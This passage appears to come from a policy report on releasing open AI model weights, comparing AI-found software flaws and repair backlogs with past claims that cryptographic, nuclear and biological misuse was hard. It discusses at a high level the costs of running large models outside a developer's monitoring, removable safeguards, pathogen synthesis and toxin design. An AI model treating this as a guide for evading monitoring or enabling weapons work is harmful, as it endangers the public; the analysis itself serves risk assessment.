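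Repairs went much more slowly elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that by the same date Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws and could confirm that 97 of the flaws, or about 6%, had been repaired. That count evidently leaves out some repairs, since Mozilla alone had made more. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and repair flaws, rather than on how fast they could find them.

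The count also came six weeks after the programme began, so it can't show how many repairs were ready when GLM-5.3's weights appeared in late August. At the same pace, maintainers would have repaired about 300 of the 1,596 (19%) by then. They may have sped up, because repairs lag behind reports. But they would have had to work about five times as fast to repair them all by then, and users would still have had to install the repairs.

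Z.ai had a similar backlog. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 18 August, about ten days before the weights came out, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings. Details of 53 had been disclosed, and the other 2,383 were still secret. Secrecy gives maintainers time to fix flaws, so the register doesn't show how many remained open. Several outside groups had also contributed findings, and one security company accounted for 56% of them. Still, two weeks was very little time to fix so many flaws.

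Most defenders had no part in either programme. Project Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* refers to "millions of organizations and developers who are vulnerable". Many of those left out still benefit, because everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs. Those who depend on their own code, or on products nobody maintains, gain least. They had a few months without attackers using such a model, but couldn't use one to check their own systems. Z.ai's argument for small security teams is strongest in their case.

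The exclusion may have mattered less than it seems. Axios notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without advanced models, often at lower cost. But skilled attackers could do the same, so the delay gave less protection against them.

### If somebody else will publish anyway

Withholding weights can be useful even if somebody else later publishes a model with the same capability, because defenders can make repairs in the meantime. GLM-5.3 seems to show otherwise, since the capability spread even though Anthropic kept its weights private. But if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had them before Mozilla and the other partners had repaired anything.

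Z.ai was in a different position because it was about to end the delay. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both scored zero on Anthropic's exploit test, so attackers apparently couldn't download an equivalent of GLM-5.3 yet. Z.ai could reasonably say that another company would match the model eventually, but its release still added danger for however long that would have taken.

In the waiting calculation, $r$, the chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway, therefore depends on how long the developer waits. Suppose, for illustration, that an equivalent open-weight model takes five months to appear on average and is equally likely to appear in any month. The chance that one appears within $t$ months is then

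$$1 - e^{-t/5}.$$

This gives about 9% for a two-week wait, 63% for five months and 99% for two years. The argument that others will release anyway is therefore a poor reason to refuse a short wait, though it does give good reason to doubt that one company can achieve a long one.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that governments treat this interval as an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a dangerous capability spends the most on it, and the cost then falls until many groups can afford it. Toner thinks that stopping the spread for good would require far too much control over people and computers, but that society can take the first appearance as a warning and prepare before the capability becomes common. AISI similarly treats the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to act.

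A buffer helps only if defenders prepare fast enough. Suppose defenders protect half of the remaining vulnerable systems in each fixed period, and the capability becomes public after five months. The periods below are invented.

| Time to protect half of what remains | Still vulnerable after 5 months | Percentage points gained by waiting a sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 56% | 6.1 |
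| 5 years | 94% | 1.1 |

An extra month helps defenders most in the middle row. Where repairs are very fast, defenders have nearly finished without it, and where repairs are very slow, a month makes little difference. A browser that updates itself belongs near the top of the table and old hospital equipment near the bottom, so a delay that is ample for the browser can be almost useless for the hospital equipment.

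A delay also generally does little for defence against a biological attack, because a model that is good at virology can't give a health ministry a list of flaws to repair. Vaccine developers also need to know which pathogen they face, so they can't use a five-month delay to start work on a vaccine against an unknown attack. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that was exceptionally fast.

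Screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and improving ventilation would each help against many pathogens. A delay achieves nothing if governments don't use it. A few months could be enough to bring a screening rule into force if a government had already written it and companies had the software, but would not be enough if that work had yet to begin.

Developers may not be more cautious about biology when they publish model weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models it used for comparison.

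The lags in the table of estimates are all for cybersecurity, and the lag for biological skills could be longer or shorter. But if it is also about six months, withholding one company's weights won't give biological defences the years they need. A developer who publishes a model that is strong in biology therefore can't count on defences catching up, and has to show that the difficulty of laboratory work will keep preventing misuse for years.

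## How claims of difficulty fared in cryptography, nuclear weapons and biology

A developer who counts on laboratory work staying hard for years is making a forecast. Scientists and officials have made similar forecasts since the 1940s, when they assured people a rival country was years away from an atomic bomb. Later they said a cipher would take too long to break, or a virus was too complicated to build. Several of these forecasts failed badly, but others held, and some difficulties lasted much longer than alarmed experts expected.

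### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the RSA cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but decrypting it requires the two prime numbers whose product is that number. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment, but recovering them from the product, called factoring, can take an enormous amount of work.

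Gardner described the system to readers of *Scientific American* that August in *A New Kind of Cipher*. He reported Rivest's estimate that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day. The inventors offered $100 to the first person to read a message encrypted with a slightly longer, 129-digit number. They couldn't prove that nobody would find a fast way to factor such numbers or another way to break the cipher, but Gardner wrote that they considered both possibilities "extremely remote".

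A team factored the number in April 1994, 17 years after it was published. About 600 volunteers ran the team's program on more than 1,600 computers and sent in their results over the internet. That stage took less than 220 days, and a parallel computer then did most of the remaining work in 45 hours.

Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, tried to work out where the estimate had come from, since Rivest no longer remembered. At the billion steps a second he had assumed, 40 quadrillion years is about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$ steps. That is ten times as many as the fastest published method of 1977 probably needed, so they suspected that he had miscounted the zeros. Correcting the slip would still leave four quadrillion years. They then imagined running a newer method on the same machine. It would have a fair chance of success after $5 \times 10^{15}$ steps,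 which would take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{15}}{10^{9}} = 5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about two months. The machine is the same in both calculations, so better mathematics accounts for the whole difference.

Rivest's figure measured how slow one known method was, not how soon somebody would find a better one. A reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of how long the number would go unfactored.

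After this experience, Atkins and colleagues advised against firm predictions about the 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) that many RSA users then relied on. They calculated that their own program would need at least 500,000 mips years to factor one, but warned that a newer method might do better. A mips year is a year's work for a computer that carries out a million instructions a second. In 1999 another team used the newer method and needed roughly 8,000 mips years. By 2015 someone could factor the original 129-digit number in about a day on rented computers for $30.

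RSA itself survived because the failed claim concerned a particular size of number, and users could switch to longer ones.

### The cipher that was supposed to last 15 years

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, came with a more careful promise. IBM designed it, and the US National Bureau of Standards adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified government data. Banks came to depend on it too. A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are

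$$2^{56} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{16}$$

possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one at a time.

Two critics at Stanford University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, argued that 56 bits were too few. They proposed a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would get through every key in

$$\frac{7.2 \times 10^{16}}{10^{6} \times 10^{6}} = 7.2 \times 10^{4}\ \text{seconds},$$

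or 20 hours.

The bureau held two expert workshops in 1976, partly to examine this threat. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records the first group's estimate that a machine able to find a key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, report widely differing opinions from the second. One estimate was at least $72 million, and one participant put the cost at $200 million and predicted nobody would ever build the machine. Others claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The group concluded 56 bits were adequate "at present" for business.

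The National Bureau of Standards told critics that DES would withstand any practical attack for its expected life of 15 years and that the bureau would review the standard every five years, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the bureau's successor, NIST. This claim was much better than Rivest's because it gave a price for the attack and a date by which the claim might fail.

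The claim that DES would be hard to break roughly held. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, judges that DES stayed secure up to the mid-1990s, several times as long as officials could reasonably have expected. Researchers found two mathematical shortcuts in the early 1990s, but these required impractically large amounts of encrypted text. Faster and cheaper chips ended the cipher's useful life, as Diffie and Hellman had expected.

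The *Overview* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights non-profit, recounts that in 1993 the engineer Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would try every key in seven hours. If cost scales with speed, a 20-hour version would have cost about $350,000, roughly a two-hundredth of the $72 million estimate. The participants who expected costs to fall tenfold every five years were also wrong, because a tenfold fall from Diffie and Hellman's $20 million took nearly ten years. Both comparisons are between machines that existed only on paper.

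### Fifty-six hours

The worst official claims came after Wiener's design. The Clinton administration wanted access to encrypted messages, and its officials argued that the police couldn't simply break the ciphers. In June 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a House committee that the bureau lacked the technology to break them. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, cited a recent public contest in which 78,000 computers had taken 96 days to break one DES message. In March 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told senators that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months.

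Four months after Litt's testimony, EFF won another such contest with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, EFF announced. At that speed it would try every key in

$$\frac{7.2 \times 10^{16}}{8.8 \times 10^{10}} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is 9.5 days. On average a search succeeds halfway through, after a little under five days, so EFF was somewhat lucky. The following January its machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF (1999).

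EFF accepted that some of the testimony might have been literally true. The officials had described searches by networks of general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to the job, and had left out purpose-built chips. EFF accused them of lying or incompetence. EFF had a political interest because it opposed the government's encryption policy, but it published the complete design of its machine, so anyone could check it.

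Crowell also miscalculated when he said the 78,000 computers would have needed 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. Eight extra bits multiply the number of keys by 256, and 256 times 96 days is about 67 years. Here is how long EFF's machine would take to try every key at other lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 6.6 years |
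| 75 bits | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 13,600 years |
| 90 bits | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 450 million years |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ years |

A group of cryptographers that included Diffie, Rivest and Wiener had used this kind of calculation in 1996 to recommend keys of at least 75 bits for messages of the time and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The 15 extra bits allowed for attackers becoming about 33,000 times more capable. Few people who claim that something is hard allow for so much progress. It is easy to do so in cryptography because a longer key requires little extra computation.

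The bureau's critics argued in the 1970s that its five-year reviews had a weakness, because encrypted data would stay sensitive for longer than five years and DES would be hard to replace once people used it widely. A review can change the cipher for future messages, but an eavesdropper can keep a recorded message until cheaper machines can break it. Published model weights raise the same problem, because a later review can change future releases but not the copies people have already downloaded.

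### The Soviet bomb arrives early

Claims about the difficulty of physical projects have also been wrong, though by smaller margins. After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, American experts disagreed about how long the Soviet Union would need to make one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had thought that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take 20, because he considered Soviet industry weak and believed the country lacked good uranium ore.

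By July 1948, CIA analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, according to a history published by the CIA. They repeated those dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The analysts had acknowledged how little they knew. In one report, they called any estimate of Soviet production ten years ahead "at best educated guesswork". The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, blames tight Soviet security and says the CIA office responsible was so absorbed by broad questions about Soviet intentions that it treated nuclear work as marginal. Spies had also given the Soviet Union detailed information about the American design, and Soviet geologists and occupation forces found more uranium than Groves had thought possible.

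The most probable date given for a Soviet bomb was almost eight years after August 1945. The Soviet Union took four years, so that estimate was wrong by a factor of about two, while Rivest's was wrong by many orders of magnitude. One reason may be that a new idea can remove almost all the work from a calculation, whereas a country that wants plutonium still has to build and run a reactor. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the difference suggests that it is easier to put limits on how wrong an estimate of industrial work can be.

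### A bomb on paper

In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how far physicists could get in designing a nuclear bomb from published sources. For this Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons, the laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. Three of them, working part-time, produced a workable design in about three years, according to a State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive. The Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) summarises interviews with the participants, according to which the bomb, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

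The result showed that secrecy about the design was not enough to stop a country with good physicists, but it did not show that three physicists could make a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is nothing like producing the nuclear material, making the parts and assembling the device without dying. The nuclear material in particular has remained hard to get.

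The participants also had help that a secret group would lack. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment on paper, and weapons experts at the laboratory told them what would have happened. The experts also judged the final design, whereas a group working alone might produce an equally good design and not know whether it would work.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, from interviews with American weapons designers, that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which designers acquire from experienced colleagues and from tests. If so, the ability to design them could fade when a generation retires without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that several countries took longer to build a bomb than the original American project did, even though those countries knew it was possible and had far more information. Britain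 needed more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

That comparison is suggestive, but later programmes differed in money and urgency as well as in skill. Few countries could match the budget of the wartime American project. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is compatible with the Livermore result, since the physicists worked out a design by reading, and it was the countries trying to build a weapon that found they needed more than reading.

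### Horsepox

Biology has no failed claim as clear as cryptography's estimate of 40 quadrillion years, but its claims of difficulty have gradually weakened. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using its published genetic sequence. The poliovirus genome has about 7,500 genetic letters. Poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, have genomes of around 200,000 letters, and many people found the difference reassuring. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories in the world have official permission to keep the virus.

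In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. They wanted to develop a safer vaccine. Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta did the work with DNA from a commercial supplier, reportedly in about six months and for about $100,000. The horsepox genome is about 28 times as long as poliovirus's.

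Specialists disagreed about how much the horsepox synthesis changed. In 2010 another group had synthesised a bacterial genome of more than a million letters, so length alone was no longer a convincing barrier. Experts advising the World Health Organization had concluded in 2015 that recreating the smallpox virus had become possible. The horsepox work confirmed their view and weakened the case for still treating the genome's size as a barrier.

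According to the World Health Organization's account of a talk Evans gave in 2016, the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time. But Evans had studied poxviruses for decades, and his laboratory already had trained staff, equipment and permission to do the work. Nearly everyone else could still fail at something that is unexceptional for such a laboratory.

### When misuse stayed hard

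The best evidence that biological attacks are hard comes from people who attempted them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 1990s and recruited science graduates. The head of its biological work had been a graduate student in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. In 1993 its members released anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but investigators later found that the strain was harmless.

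The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks also injured thousands, but they fell far short of the cult's plans. It had built a factory to produce sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as intended, and members made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry.

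Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a study published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They attributed the cult's biological failures partly to missing tacit knowledge and to its habit of choosing people for loyalty, and concluded that it had found chemical weapons easier. They were not reassured by this record, and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, since most attempts are harmless but one may not be.

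The Soviet Union had far greater resources. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Secrecy, which Ouagrham-Gormley blames for slow learning, hampered this programme too. Moving production to a new site could take years, even when the staff there had written procedures and help from people who had done the work before. An accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people.

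Yet the programme did produce weapons in large quantities. It is strong evidence both that biological weapons are hard to make and that enough money and time can overcome the difficulty. For a developer deciding whether to release weights, the first finding matters if the concern is a small group, and the second if it is a state.

### Alarms that went wrong

Forecasts that a difficulty would soon disappear have failed too. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade six countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and most experts believed that Israel also had them. Kennedy's fear was reasonable if the main obstacle was design, but material, cost, treaties and alliances did more than design to limit the number.

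In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. No terrorist attack on the scale it feared took place, though the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in August 2013.

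One miss is only weak evidence against forecasters who said "more likely than not". Suppose they meant 60%, and a sceptic had put the chance at 5%. Five years without an attack had a probability of 40% on the commission's view and 95% on the sceptic's, which favours the sceptic by a factor of about 2.4. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely should end up about 70% confident in the sceptic's. The commission could also reply that governments did act, although nobody can show that their actions prevented an attack. The forecast also depended on how many people would try as well as on how hard they would find it, and there may have been few attempts.

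The best-known false alarm in AI concerned GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. The company released larger versions in stages and published the full weights that November. It reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

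Supporters of open release often cite GPT-2 as proof that developers exaggerate. The predicted wave of misuse didn't arrive within nine months, and no later evidence suggests that GPT-2 did serious damage. But the kinds of misuse OpenAI named were real. Criminals now use much better models to write scams, so OpenAI was wrong only about the model and the timing. Nobody knew in advance how convincing text had to be before criminals would use it, and waiting nine months to find out was a fairly small sacrifice. GPT-2 gives developers good reason to doubt vague warnings, but little reason to doubt a measured result such as a working exploit.

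### What a list of failures can prove

The failed claims of difficulty that skeptics list are a biased sample, because people write about spectacular failures but rarely about claims that held up. Suppose experts make 100 such claims and ten turn out to be wrong. If people remember nine of the ten wrong claims but only nine of the 90 correct ones, half of the claims they remember would be wrong, although the true rate is one in ten.

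The timing of the outcomes makes the bias worse. A claim that something will always be hard can fail on a particular day, as the claim about the 129-digit number did in April 1994, but it can never finally succeed. The claim about 128-bit keys will therefore never count as a success. Only claims with an end date, such as the 15-year life of DES, can succeed.

A list of false alarms is also unrepresentative. People who want to publish weights mention GPT-2 and the 2008 commission but leave out the scientists who warned early that DES keys were too short. Nobody has assembled a complete set of claims from either side, so the cases here can't provide a failure rate to apply to the next model. They are more useful for showing how particular claims went wrong.

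Experts also achieved most of the feats on the list. The Livermore participants had doctorates in physics, EFF's team included specialists in cryptography and chip design, and Evans led an established virology laboratory. Their successes refute the claim that a task is impossible or requires a government, but they are weak evidence about what novices can do.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the most successful biological attacker of recent decades had the training and access that Aum Shinrikyo's members lacked.

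An expert's feat sometimes becomes available to novices, but the time this takes varies widely. Breaking DES required a specialist team in 1998. By 2012 anyone could pay an online service to find a key within about a day, and customers didn't need the team's skill because the service did the work. A nuclear weapon design like Livermore's has been possible for 60 years, but no private group is known to have built a weapon. The horsepox paper has been public since 2018, but reading it does not give someone a virologist's skills.

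### Which kinds of claim failed

Sorting the cases by the supposed source of the difficulty is more informative than counting them.

| Source of the difficulty | Where it gave way | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | The 129-digit number, DES | Much longer keys |
| Ignorance of a design | The Soviet bomb, the Livermore experiment | No clear case here |
| Materials and factories | The Soviet Union, with a large state effort | Private groups seeking nuclear weapons, Aum's sarin factory |
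| Laboratory skill | Horsepox, for an expert team | Aum's biological attacks |

Claims that misuse was hard because of the computing or missing information it required held up worst. They failed because someone found a better method, built hardware for the purpose or read the published literature carefully. Claims based on the need for materials and practical skill held up better for small groups, but determined states overcame those difficulties.

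Two of the claims about computing shared a mistake. Rivest based his calculation on the best method known in 1977, and the officials of 1997 and 1998 based theirs on ordinary computers. Both treated the difficulty of one method as the difficulty of the task. AI developers make the same mistake when they test a model with basic tools or a small budget and conclude that attackers could do no better. A claim that the safeguards in published weights are too expensive to remove, or that a model is too weak at hacking to matter, belongs in the first row of the table. Developers who make such a claim should expect it to stop being true, and should state how much progress it allows for, as the cryptographers did in 1996.

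AI developers can't completely copy the cryptographers' solution. Adding 15 bits to a key makes a brute-force search about 33,000 times longer and barely slows honest users. Making an AI model 33,000 times worse at hacking would probably ruin it for programmers too. Claims about what an AI model can't do therefore have much thinner margins than good ciphers do, and a modest improvement in methods can overturn them.

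Claims that laboratory work makes biological misuse hard have held up better, at least for novices and small groups. But every group in that record worked without a capable AI adviser, and some of their failures look like mistakes that good advice could have prevented, such as the Aum cult's release of a harmless strain. Newer models no longer make several of the errors that misled AI users in the 2025 laboratory trial. A developer who cites Aum as evidence that misuse is hard should therefore separate the cult's failures of judgement, which a model might correct, from its failures in the laboratory and factory, which a model may not.

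## How software differs from physical materials

Difficulties that depended on materials lasted longer than those that depended on computing, partly because of the nature of materials. A model's weights are a file, while arms control has mostly dealt with substances such as fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion), precursors (the chemicals used to make a poison), and pathogens (the organisms that cause disease).

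| | Model weights | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Nobody can copy it, only produce more in large plants | Each batch takes new ingredients and work | Low for a trained person, because they multiply |
| Recall | Impossible after download | Possible while inspectors know where it is | Possible for unused stock | Possible for laboratory stocks, not after an outbreak |
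| Detection | Very hard for a stored file, easier for a large computer running it | Radiation and missing stock can reveal it | Trade records and chemical tests | Hard until people fall ill |
| Decay | None, though newer models overtake it | Negligible over a human lifetime | Months to decades | Often fast in the open, very slow in a freezer |
| Improvement by users | Common, and easy to share | Requires industrial plants | Requires chemists and equipment | Requires expertise, though pathogens also evolve unaided |
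| Where supply can be controlled | The developer before release, then hosting sites, chips and cloud companies | Enrichment plants, reactors and stores | Manufacturers and exporters | Laboratories, culture collections and DNA suppliers, but not nature |

### Copying and recall

The published weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Featherless, a company that sells access to open-weight models. That is less than the 2.8 terabytes they would need at one byte per weight, because Moonshot stored most of them more compactly. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in

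$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} \approx 12{,}500\ \text{seconds},$$

or about three and a half hours. The person who supplied the copy still has the weights afterwards. A thief who takes plutonium leaves a store with less plutonium in it, which an inspector can discover.

Authorities tried to control both physical parts and digital files from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying the network's uranium centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya never received them. Investigators later found digital nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network. Switzerland destroyed the files, but nobody could establish whether other copies existed.

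Developers who try to recall weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its Hugging Face page. People who had downloaded the model kept it, and some uploaded it again.

Improved versions of a model spread as easily as the original. A chemist who finds a better way to purify a precursor can publish the method, but anyone who uses it still has to buy the ingredients and do the work.

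### Pathogens are the awkward case

Weights don't decay and fissile material barely does, but the two differ sharply in most other rows of the table. Pathogens are more like weights. A small sample can become a large one without a factory, and an infectious pathogen can keep multiplying after its release without the attacker's help. Nobody can recall it at that point, just as a developer can't recall downloaded weights.

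Storage doesn't reliably destroy pathogens either. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which suggests it had been frozen in the meantime. Many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it.

The physical barriers to a biological attack are concentrated before the pathogen's release. An attacker has to obtain or make the first working sample, and failing to do so prevents the attack. After release, a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas an attacker who wants to harm twice as many people with a chemical weapon generally needs more of the chemical. A claim that biological misuse is hard therefore relies on fewer obstacles to prevent a much larger possible harm than the same claim about chemical weapons.

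### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone can copy K3, but running it takes machines that few individuals own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, to serve the model efficiently. A single user needs fewer. AMD says one machine with eight of its MI355X accelerators has enough memory, and a user's post on Hugging Face puts the practical minimum for Nvidia chips at eight B300s.

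Featherless estimates that two suitable machines, with 16 older Nvidia accelerators in total, cost about $740,000, not including electricity, networking and an engineer. Renting the accelerators costs between $35,000 and $50,000 a month. Featherless wants customers to pay for its service instead, so it has a reason to choose figures that make owning the hardware look expensive.

Monthly figures also exaggerate the barrier for someone who needs the model only briefly. At the median rental price that Featherless quotes, $4.29 per accelerator per hour, ten hours on 16 accelerators would cost

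$$16 \times 10 \times \$4.29 \approx \$690.$$

Setting the model up takes some skill and time, and a cloud company may ask who the customer is. Still, most people who could use K3 for a serious cyberattack could afford $690.

K3 can also run slowly from a server's ordinary memory. Featherless calculates a ceiling of about 11 tokens per second and expects much less in practice. At that ceiling, using the ten-million-token budget in Lyptus Research's hacking tests would take ten and a half days. That would hinder someone trying to break into a defended network, but not necessarily someone searching published code for flaws. Heavily compressed versions need less memory, but even the smallest takes up 466 gigabytes, while the largest consumer graphics cards have 32. Compression that severe also badly damages the model.

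Many users won't run K3 themselves. Featherless sells access through a $50-a-month plan and advertises that it doesn't log prompts or replies, which a law firm might want. But its customers can then use K3 without their own hardware and without the monitoring that Moonshot could do on its own service. Companies that host open-weight models can still install filters and ban customers, but the developer doesn't control whether they do.

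### How fast the hardware barrier falls

*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of the cost of running benchmarks, found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. It attributes the decline to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If the trend continued and applied to harmful tasks, work that costs $690 with K3 would cost $69 to $138 after one year and $7 to $28 after two. The study covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so applying it to hacking or virology is a guess.

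The decline comes partly from new models that do the same work with fewer weights. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

K3 will keep its 2.8 trillion weights unless someone prunes it, so the barrier to running the version Moonshot published falls only as fast as hardware gets cheaper and the software for running it improves. Those changes can still be quick. According to the same Hugging Face post, an open helper model that drafts text for K3 to check raised K3's speed on one set of accelerators from 118 to 370 tokens per second. A developer who claims that a model is too large to misuse should therefore estimate when attackers will be able to afford to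 run it if it is released. The developer should also estimate when somebody will publish a small model that does the same work, which doesn't depend on that release.

Hardware is also a physical thing that governments can control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Accelerators are an obvious candidate because few companies make them and a large cluster is hard to hide. Controls on them could limit who trains and serves the biggest models, but would do little about gaming cards that people already own.

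### Where the harm ends

Physical controls protect people when an attacker has to supply a dangerous material. They don't help much if the attack needs only a computer, or if the victim already owns the machinery that does the damage.

| Harm | Where it ends | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive synthetic images | On a screen | A computer |
| Data theft and extortion | On the victim's computers | A computer, and a way to receive money |
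| Cyberattack on a power grid | In the victim's equipment | A computer and knowledge of that equipment |
| Shooting with a printed gun | In a person's body | A printer, ammunition and usually some metal parts |
| Chemical attack | In people's bodies | Precursors, equipment and skilled work |
| Biological attack | In people's bodies, possibly spreading between them | A pathogen, a laboratory and skilled work |

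Hacking a power grid is a software attack, though its physical effects make it easy to misclassify. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without having to buy, build or transport anything dangerous. Screening every sale of chemicals and DNA would not have made that attack any harder.

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case of a harm that involves no physical difficulty. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation found that offenders relied mainly on openly published image software, which they could run offline without anybody seeing what they made.

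Video followed once the models were good enough. The foundation confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures don't show which model made each video, and they depend partly on where analysts looked. But better searching is unlikely to explain an increase of more than 200-fold.

A claim that it is hard to use a model to make child sexual abuse images can rest only on the model being unable to make them or on safeguards that survive retraining. This is because the model does every step, and the remaining defences act after the image exists. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate such images. Such a law may deter people with something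 to lose, and it would let the police act before an offender shares anything, but they would first have to find the model file.

### Forty thousand designs and no substance

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues set a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The researchers did the work as a warning and withheld operational detail.

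The researchers made none of the molecules. The toxicity of the new ones was only a prediction, and some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The model produced almost two candidates a second, but a chemist who made and tested one a week would need about 770 years to finish the list.

An attacker would want only one poison, which makes the new designs even less useful, because poisons that could kill many people have been in the scientific literature for decades. Aum Shinrikyo chose sarin, which was already known, and its factory still failed. Someone who can't produce a known agent gains nothing from the design of a stronger one, which may well be harder to produce.

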